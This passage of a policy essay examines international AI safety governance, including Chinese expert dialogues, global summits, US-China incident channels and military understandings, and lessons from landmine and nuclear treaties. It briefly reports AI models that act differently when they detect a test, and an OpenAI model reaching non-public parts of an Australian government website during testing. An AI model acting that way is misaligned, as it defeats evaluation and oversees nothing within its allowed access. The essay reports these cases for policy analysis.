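| Test | What would pass | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | A legal duty to test for catastrophic risks or limit them | The framework is voluntary, and binding AI rules have mainly served control of political content |
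| Budgets | Public money and staff for work on these risks | CnAISDA seemed to have neither in mid-2025 |
| Testing of Chinese models | Independent tests that can delay or stop a release | Several institutes run tests, but their quality is sometimes unclear |
| The military | Officers in the talks, or limits on military AI | Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons |

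China is closest to passing the first test. In a Chinese television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory law but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Guidance can also lead quickly to formal standards. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and some of them were in effect by the following autumn. But those standards covered labels for AI-generated content, which suit a government that wants to control information. A standard on loss of control would be much more informative.

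Chinese organizations do test AI models for safety, but the testing has few consequences. CnAISDA's members have checked, for example, whether models could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also published tests in which most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments that adapt an international set from 2024. The two CAICT employees who signed the Shanghai statement hold posts in the industry alliance that published the commitments, but the Shanghai meeting did not produce the commitments, which came first.

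The dialogues look weakest at reaching the military. Senior Soviet defense officials at least observed the 1967 talks in Moscow. No comparable person appears on the IDAIS lists, although officers could be following the talks unseen, and other dialogues do discuss national security. The nuclear agreement is a partial exception, but it required little of either leader, since neither is likely to have wanted to give AI control over nuclear weapons.

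Passing all four tests would show that Beijing was serious, but not that dialogue was the reason. An accident in a Chinese laboratory could lead to the same rules and budgets. The dialogues would deserve more credit if a Chinese rule adopted a specific proposal developed at a meeting that the rule's drafters had attended.

### Access, motives and suspicion

Critics can reasonably doubt that these scientists reach decision makers. No public evidence suggests that Yao or Xue is as close to Xi as Evgeny Velikhov was to Gorbachev. Fu has left office. Singer and colleagues describe concern about AI safety as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Private meetings also cannot give the "green light from the top" that Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees as the reason official talks matter (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

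Chinese officials may already have some political approval to work on AI safety. Xi himself has now spoken of loss of control, so an official who wants to fund research on it can quote him. That official will then need technical advice, which Chinese scientists can give and foreign colleagues can help to improve. Matt Sheehan suggested at the same Brookings event that the two sides exchange methods for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. This would improve safety practices in both countries without requiring either to limit its own AI, but it would fall far short of a verified halt. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data.

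Either government may also use the talks for its own ends. Former American officials value the official dialogue partly for what it reveals about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity. Beijing also gains prestige from hosting famous scientists, whatever it does afterward. After Xi's July speech, his September summit with President Trump still ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

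Such motives are a reason for participants to be careful about what they share, but they are also why governments allow the meetings. The KGB observed the 1967 talks, and the ABM Treaty still followed. The danger is greater if talks become a substitute for action, which is a good reason to check the four tests every year instead of counting speeches.

Political suspicion is the most serious threat to expert dialogue. On 14 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry rebuked Dario Amodei of Anthropic for an essay that warned about AI but described the race as one between democracies and authoritarian governments. The same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), which included its own warning about self-improving AI. Beijing was willing to hear about the danger from its own committee, but not from an American executive who also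 called China a rival. Scientists have an advantage here, as long as nobody in Beijing comes to see them as agents of American companies.

Suspicion in Washington could damage the dialogues just as much. The American government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research with China. The dialogues have survived so far, with five meetings in under three years, two of them in China. But they depend on visas, institutional permission and small grants, which politicians or nervous donors can withdraw quickly. An American campaign that won support for AI safety by stoking fear of China would make such withdrawals more likely, and the movement could lose one of its few ways of reaching Beijing.

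## Assessing what government summits on AI have delivered

Governments have met repeatedly about AI since 2023. They have agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other when something goes wrong. But no agreement so far limits how powerful a model anyone may build.

### Four summits without a binding rule

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed.

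| Summit | Who signed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, but not China. Sixteen companies made separate promises | Governments would work on shared risk thresholds. Companies would publish safety plans and stop work on models they could not make safe enough |
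| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Countries would cooperate voluntarily, mainly on spreading AI's benefits |

None of the summit declarations is legally binding. The United States and China both signed the first and the last, but the last contains much less about danger. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against too much regulation. The following year, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told delegates in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

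The companies' promises in Seoul were more specific than anything the governments signed. The companies were supposed to publish their safety plans before the Paris summit, but several missed the deadline and suffered no penalty.

The summits' most durable results are funded organizations. Britain still funds the institute it announced at Bletchley, and the international scientific report commissioned there, led by Yoshua Bengio, is now published regularly. The Trump administration kept the American institute but removed "safety" from its name in 2025.

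A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 meeting in Spain signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. The next year it created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

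In 2024, UN advisers counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles for AI but found no global framework that would put them into effect. Natorski writes that only a few countries take part continuously in the most important efforts. Talks on autonomous weapons, which began under a UN weapons convention in 2014, work by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty.

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the work. The United States will also have to change its position, since Trump said four days before Guterres's call that he opposed global rules.

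Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because some of the companies most likely to cause an incident have promised to share them.

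### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided for no inspections or follow-up talks, but it was the first time the two leaders had jointly named something AI should not do.

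The next steps came under Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026. Relations were tense before the first meeting, in Beijing in May. Kratsios had accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that the visit produced few major new deals. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued more hopefully that the meeting helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue.

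The second meeting, in Washington in September, achieved more than Trump had predicted. On the morning of 24 September he said AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Late the next night the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

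Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterward that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

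A fourth meeting is likely at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The known business is mostly trade, and Reuters expects the leaders to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January. AI may come up, but as of 5 December neither government has announced an AI agreement for them to sign.

### Where the two accounts differ

An agreement that only one side describes is weaker than one that both describe in the same terms.

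| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity" | "Strategic stability", without the added phrase |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and an incident channel | An "AI dialogue", to meet in November, and an incident channel |
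| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails, and humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The September accounts differ only in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it AI throughout. The difference seems harmless unless the two governments later disagree about which systems the dialogue covers.

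The Shenzhen accounts differ on substance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's call to keep AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to the military point and chosen not to publicize it, or Bessent may have read a general remark about human control as a military promise. Beijing included the nuclear commitment in its own summary in 2024, so the omission this time is a reason for caution about Bessent's account.

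Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement when a drone selects a single target, while the second would let the drone select it alone once a general had launched the operation. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a low standard. One officer approving every target at the pace of the Maven-assisted strikes on the first day of the Iran war would have met it with less than 90 seconds for each.

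The two governments' wording can converge, however. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the phrase "fairness and reciprocity" appeared only in the American account of the May meeting. By September, the Chinese account had adopted the phrase, describing a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026)). The two accounts of the military understanding could converge too, and the Chinese account of the Miami meeting will be an early test. For now, Liu's phrase for the pattern after the May visit, "a mutually useful ambiguity", describes it well (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026)).

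### What the agreements leave out

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly which incidents it would report, who would answer the line or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

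During an internal test in June this year, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but its government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the incident would have been serious enough to report if the website had been Chinese. The US government also could not have warned China until it had heard from OpenAI.

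The Cold War offers better precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. A 1971 agreement required them to report certain events to each other, including any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The next year their navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions at sea and began to meet every year to review them. A comparable AI agreement might require a warning whenever a model enters another country's power grid or military network without permission.

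A communication channel between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined. An AI incident could unfold much faster than that one did, so a channel staffed by technicians on both sides would be more useful than one that needs a minister's approval for each call.

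There is no known way to verify compliance with the military understanding. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Even a perfect incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026) therefore proposes in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent seemed open to part of this, saying on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary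 did not list that subject. By 17 November, neither government had announced a date for that month's session, and it is unclear whether they counted the Shenzhen summit as the session.

### What produced these steps

No official has given a detailed account of why the two governments agreed to talk, so the explanations below rest mostly on timing and on who negotiated.

AI incidents probably influenced the form of the September agreement. A channel for reporting incidents is a natural response after American companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into outside systems. But the incidents cannot have started the process, because AI was already on the leaders' agenda in May, before the June breach in Australia.

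Leaders' own interests best explain which proposals succeeded. Neither Trump nor Xi gave up anything he is known to have wanted. Trump accepted a dialogue, a hotline and an undefined set of guardrails, none of which slows American companies. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi's call for human control of AI fits the Communist Party's general desire for control, and it makes China look responsible while Trump rejects global rules.

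Some Chinese commentators argue instead that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). This is doubtful because American companies still have the strongest models, and Bessent's stated aim is to keep it that way.

Trade bargaining influenced who held the AI talks and when. In 2025 the US and Chinese governments set up an economic track under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and a political track under Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bessent and He, rather than the diplomats, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)), where Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel. Three days later the two countries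 extended their trade truce by two months, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026).

There is no public evidence that either side traded an AI promise for a tariff cut. The November talks also survived a new dispute. On the 16th the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days later. The arrangement is risky because the officials who run the AI talks will be the ones fighting over tariffs if the trade truce collapses.

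The influence of expert advice is hard to trace. Specialists had recommended crisis channels and exchanges of testing methods, including in unofficial Track II talks, before Bessent put similar items on his agenda. He may have taken the ideas from these specialists, his own staff or Cold War precedents. No published document connects a particular adviser to the September agreement.

**Public concern** is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Fully autonomous killing had the least support of any military use in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, so the leaders agreed on something popular. But the largest recent protests cannot have caused the agreements, because they happened afterward. The American "AI freeze" walkout took place almost a month after the September summit, and the November march in London came two days after the Shenzhen meeting.

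Bessent presented the military understanding on television as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which suggests he expected viewers to like it. Voters may therefore have made the agreement more attractive without having asked for it. This is weaker influence than campaigners want, but it is still useful because a politician who boasts about a promise gives the public a reason to ask later whether he kept it.

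### Campaigners at the summits

The global summits have opened up over time, though the drafting of their statements has not. The British government invited around a hundred people to Bletchley, most of them officials, executives and researchers. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter complaining that the people most affected by AI had no say. PauseAI protested outside. France invited many more civil society groups to Paris in 2025 and held an online consultation beforehand with about 11,000 participants. India opened much of its summit to the public.

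Attending the summits did not give outside groups a vote on the text. Natorski, who attended several UN and military AI meetings, found that companies and civil society groups participate widely but that governments still decide the agenda, negotiate the commitments and carry them out. The summits with the widest participation also produced the weakest warnings about catastrophic risk. France and India wanted to promote investment, and many of the invited groups cared more about jobs, bias or access to technology, so campaigners may not have caused the weaker warnings. But wider participation has not so far led to stronger commitments on the dangers that worry PauseAI.

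The meetings between Trump and Xi had no comparable role for civil society. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attended both the Beijing and Washington summits, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia had a direct interest in how many chips China could buy. No one with similar access is known to have represented people who want AI to slow down.

### Whether quiet agreements last

Diplomats often argue that private talks make concessions easier, and the September summit is a good example. Bessent spent the weekend before it negotiating an incident channel while Trump was telling the public to expect no change. If American campaigners had publicly and loudly demanded the channel, hawks might have attacked it as a concession to China, and Beijing might have asked for something in return. Vague wording also helps, because each leader can describe the result as his own side prefers.

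The opposing view is that governments can easily drop an agreement that nobody outside government defends. The Geneva talks of 2024 support this view, since they stopped after one round and hardly anyone complained. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration and refused to sign the Paris one 15 months later, also with few political consequences. The September agreement has no more legal protection than these did. It needed no ratification, so either president could end it without anyone else's approval.

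Public support does not guarantee that an agreement will survive. Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice, although it had millions of active defenders. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow has lasted for more than 60 years without a public movement to support it. It costs almost nothing and benefits both sides, and each side has staff whose job is to keep it working. On this evidence, an AI incident channel could survive without a public campaign if the two governments that set it up gave it staff and tested it regularly.

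A limit on AI training would be a harder case, because both countries would have to give something up every year and companies would lobby to end it. None of the AI summits has produced such a limit, so we can't tell from their record whether quiet diplomacy could secure one. The nuclear precedents suggest combining quiet diplomacy with public scrutiny. Norman Cousins carried messages to Khrushchev in private, but Kennedy then had to defend the test ban treaty in public, and anyone could read its text.

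The Shenzhen understanding does not meet that last condition. A senator who wants to know whether the Pentagon is complying has only a few sentences from a television interview as evidence, and a Chinese journalist has even less. The two governments could keep their bargaining private and still publish the terms they agreed to.

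## Using routes that do not need every major power's consent

A final agreement to limit frontier AI worldwide may need both the United States and China, as the case against public pressure assumes, but the two countries do not have to consent at the start. Campaigners and smaller countries have written at least three treaties against weapons, starting with landmines in 1997, without the countries that rely on those weapons most. A country that leads in a technology can also hold back on its own. Both routes rely mainly on democracies, where mass mobilization has the most influence.

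### How campaigners banned landmines and nuclear weapons

By the mid-1990s, official talks on landmines had produced only modest new limits. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so the countries that used the most mines could block anything stricter. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organizations had founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban.

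In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to return 14 months later to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Governments that objected could no longer stop the others from going ahead. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a ban on making, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect in March 1999 without the United States, Russia and China, which never joined.

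Public sympathy helped the landmine campaign, especially after Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras in January 1997. But much of the work was persuading elites. Aid and human rights groups collected first-hand evidence on mines and casualties, and governments came to rely on them as experts, according to *Anti personnel landmines*, a European online course. The course also credits the end of the Cold War, which eased military threats and left smaller states freer to ignore the great powers' wishes. AI campaigners do not have similarly favourable conditions.

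The campaign against nuclear weapons used a similar method. Sympathetic governments held three conferences on the human effects of nuclear war in 2013 and 2014, then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed country took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017.

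A treaty can also fail because it requires everyone's consent. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States and China, ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

### Whether the landmine ban changed countries that stayed out

Under the landmine ban, 94 member countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the anti-landmine campaign's annual report. An AI treaty without the United States or China would also have to influence countries outside it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower argues that the mine ban changed the behavior of nonmembers, even the United States.

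| Year | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Last use in a major war |
| 1992 | Stops exports |
| 1997 | Stops production, but refuses to sign the treaty |
| 2014 | President Obama adopts almost all of the ban, except in Korea |
| 2020 | President Trump reverses this |
| 2022 | President Biden restores most of it |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifts the geographic limits on use |

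The US record looks impressive until 2020. The United States used antipersonnel mines only once after 1991, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan, according to *The work of the mine ban treaty is unfinished* (2024), an analysis by the American research organization CNA. But the first two changes came years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* summarizes research that raises the same problem for treaty members, since a government that already had no use for mines could sign and comply for that reason.

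Obama's decision is harder to dismiss, because he made it despite long-standing military objections. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces it to 25 years of argument in which campaigners and sympathetic American politicians exploited the gap between what officials said about mines and what the military did. President Clinton had championed a ban and then refused to join one. Each time officials conceded that mines did terrible harm to civilians, keeping the mines became more awkward to defend.

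This worked only in a country where campaigners could argue with officials in public for 25 years. Landmine Monitor lists China among 12 countries that have not given up production, but reports no known active production there. The stigma on mines might explain this, or China might not have needed more of them because it was at peace. Russia and Myanmar, which are also outside the treaty, have used mines extensively. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than a quarter of them in Myanmar, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

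The American changes were also easy to undo. Hegseth needed no vote in Congress to issue his memo of December 2025. The memo lets commanders decide where and when to lay mines that eventually deactivate themselves, as Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

### The withdrawals since 2025

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty while the war lasts, which the treaty does not allow. The Ukrainian foreign ministry says Russia gained an "asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of mines (quoted by Global Rift).

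The treaty lost only 3% of its members and still has 162, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the five countries that left were among the few members with a pressing military reason to want mines, so their decision is better evidence of whether members keep to the ban when they feel threatened. They are also democracies with a free press and active campaign groups, and public opinion did not keep them in.

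American critics had predicted trouble of this kind. In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, Groves and Bromund (2010) argued that joining would seriously weaken the defense of South Korea, and that writing a treaty outside the usual forums undermined responsible diplomacy and American sovereignty. Five European governments now support their military argument. Their argument about process is weaker, because the treaty bound only countries that chose to join it. If smaller countries had waited for consensus, there would probably be no ban and tens of millions more mines in storage.

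### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement, began in 2013 and borrowed much from the landmine campaign. Unlike that campaign, it is still working within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A survey by Jungherr and colleagues showed that public opinion favors the campaign.

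The CCW's 128 members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The leading proposal was to negotiate one by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night. Løvold wants a treaty, but the changes in wording speak for themselves:

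| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version. Members will spend two years working on an instrument that may or may not be binding, and any one of them can block it. The conference president, Julien Thoni, was more hopeful and expected the work to identify which weapons existing law already forbids and which ones governments could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

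The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to negotiate. Other delegates suspected this was a bargaining tactic, but the consensus rule gave Russia a veto whether or not they believed it.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons are now about where the landmine campaign was in early 1996, and they could also leave the talks that require consensus. They can build on votes such as the General Assembly's 166 to 3 decision in December 2024 to hold additional consultations in New York. But they lack a government willing to set a date for signing, as Canada did. A treaty reached this way could be worth having, because drones are cheap and dozens of countries will be able to build autonomous ones. But it would not bind the American, Russian or Chinese militaries, and countries that fear an attack by one of them would have the same reasons to withdraw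 that Finland had for withdrawing from the landmine treaty.

### Whether stigma could work on a technology that seems decisive

Landmines are useful to armies but rarely decide a war. Even so, the Pentagon kept them for Korea, where it thought it needed them, and Russia's neighbors reclaimed the option to use them when they felt threatened. Leaders who think AI will determine which country dominates the century have a much stronger reason to resist limits on it.

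Stigma has limited the use of nuclear weapons, the closest comparison, far more than their possession. No country has exploded one in war since 1945, partly because doing so would horrify the world, but nine countries keep them. A similar pattern seems plausible for AI. Campaigners might make it shameful to let a machine choose whom to kill, or to let an AI system improve itself without human supervision. Making it shameful to have a very capable model would be much harder, especially when more than a billion people use AI.

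Intrusive treaties also seem to influence non-members less. Bower compared the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China also declined to join. The court changed non-members' conduct less than the ban did, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book. The court requires governments to give up more sovereignty, and it depends more on powerful states' resources and cooperation. A verified halt to frontier AI would have both disadvantages.

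Companies may be more vulnerable to stigma than armies. The United States never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. But Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing fewer orders and the political climate. In 2023 the American government sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its existing stocks. Stigma helped end production but did not change what the military would do in an emergency. For frontier AI, ending the production of new models would achieve most of what campaigners want, because a model can become more dangerous during training but not in storage.

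Willing states that signed a treaty could use commercial power as well as shame. If the Netherlands joined, it could withhold the machines that ASML sells to makers of advanced chips, which no other company can supply. Dutch governments have already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, largely at American urging. Using the same power against the United States would be much riskier, because ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego and Washington could stop production in return. Members could more safely require safety tests for access to their markets, which would affect American and Chinese companies alike. Companies could leave in response, but few would want to give up all of Europe.

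### What restraint by the United States could reach

All the strongest public models come from three American companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, is also American. A US law would therefore cover most frontier AI development without any foreign government's consent.

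The United States unilaterally halted its nuclear tests in 1992, when Congress, after years of campaigning, imposed a nine-month moratorium. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed the spending bill that contained it. The law would have allowed a few more tests after the moratorium and then banned them all from October 1996, unless another country tested after that date. President Clinton extended the moratorium, even after China tested a bomb in October 1993. China kept testing until July 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban two months later.

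China kept testing despite the halt, but countries still reached an agreement. The United States also gave up little by halting, because it had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 40. The American lead in AI is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

The condition in the 1992 law may be more useful to AI campaigners than the halt itself. Congress could bar American companies from training beyond a certain level until a foreign developer passed it. A senator could support that without promising to let China win. But a training run in an ordinary computing center may leave no clear sign until the developer releases the model, whereas satellites and seismographs could detect most nuclear tests.

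### What the data-center votes show

Voters have already restrained the industry's data centers directly. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the data centers in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

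Once the measures were on the ballot, these results depended very little on persuading elites, and no senator or general had to agree. The results are also better evidence than a poll of how much people care, although voters on a local measure live near the site and expect higher electricity bills rather than extinction.

The effect on frontier AI is probably slight so far. A company that loses in one county can try the next, or build on federal land, which President Trump ordered agencies to offer for data centers in July 2025. The industry is also growing very fast. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, if local votes permanently blocked a tenth of new capacity, the industry would be about six weeks behind, and blocking half would put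 it nine months behind.

Local opposition could matter more if it spread to states or concentrated on the few sites large enough to train frontier models. To win there, campaigners would have to persuade a governor or a legislature, so they would again depend on elites.

### Whether the work would move to the Gulf or China

Opponents of unilateral restraint argue that development would move to other countries. Europe's experience with genetically modified crops supports them. Protests in the late 1990s led European governments to stop approving new ones for several years. By 2018 farmers in the European Union grew about 0.1 million hectares of such crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. The protesters got the result they wanted in Europe but did little to stop the technology elsewhere. That may be enough for people worried about what they eat, but it would not be enough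 for those worried about an AI system escaping human control, since it would not matter much where the system escaped from.

For AI, the two most likely destinations differ in how much control Washington has over them.

**The Gulf** has money and energy, and the United Arab Emirates is building an AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi that is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI among its first customers. That is about five times the estimated power of Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. But the campus needs American chips, which American companies need licenses to export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed an Emirati company and a Saudi one to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts, less than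 a tenth of what Colossus 2 uses. Later licenses can raise the total, but the American government has to approve each one.

A county in Virginia cannot stop a project from moving to Abu Dhabi, but a federal government that wanted a pause could, by refusing to export the chips and forbidding American companies to train above the limit anywhere in the world.

**China** is a more serious problem for a pause. It has plenty of electricity and skilled engineers, and no American law binds its companies. Its main shortage is chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Chinese companies also buy some foreign chips legally, smuggle others, and rent more in third countries.

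American export controls slow China without its consent, so premise 1 is too strong. They may also make consent harder to get later, and each year of restrictions gives Beijing more reason to build its own supply chain. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

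### How much Chinese developers depend on American models

Supporters of unilateral restraint reply that followers would slow down as well, partly because of distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers improve largely by copying American models, they will have less to copy when the Americans stop.

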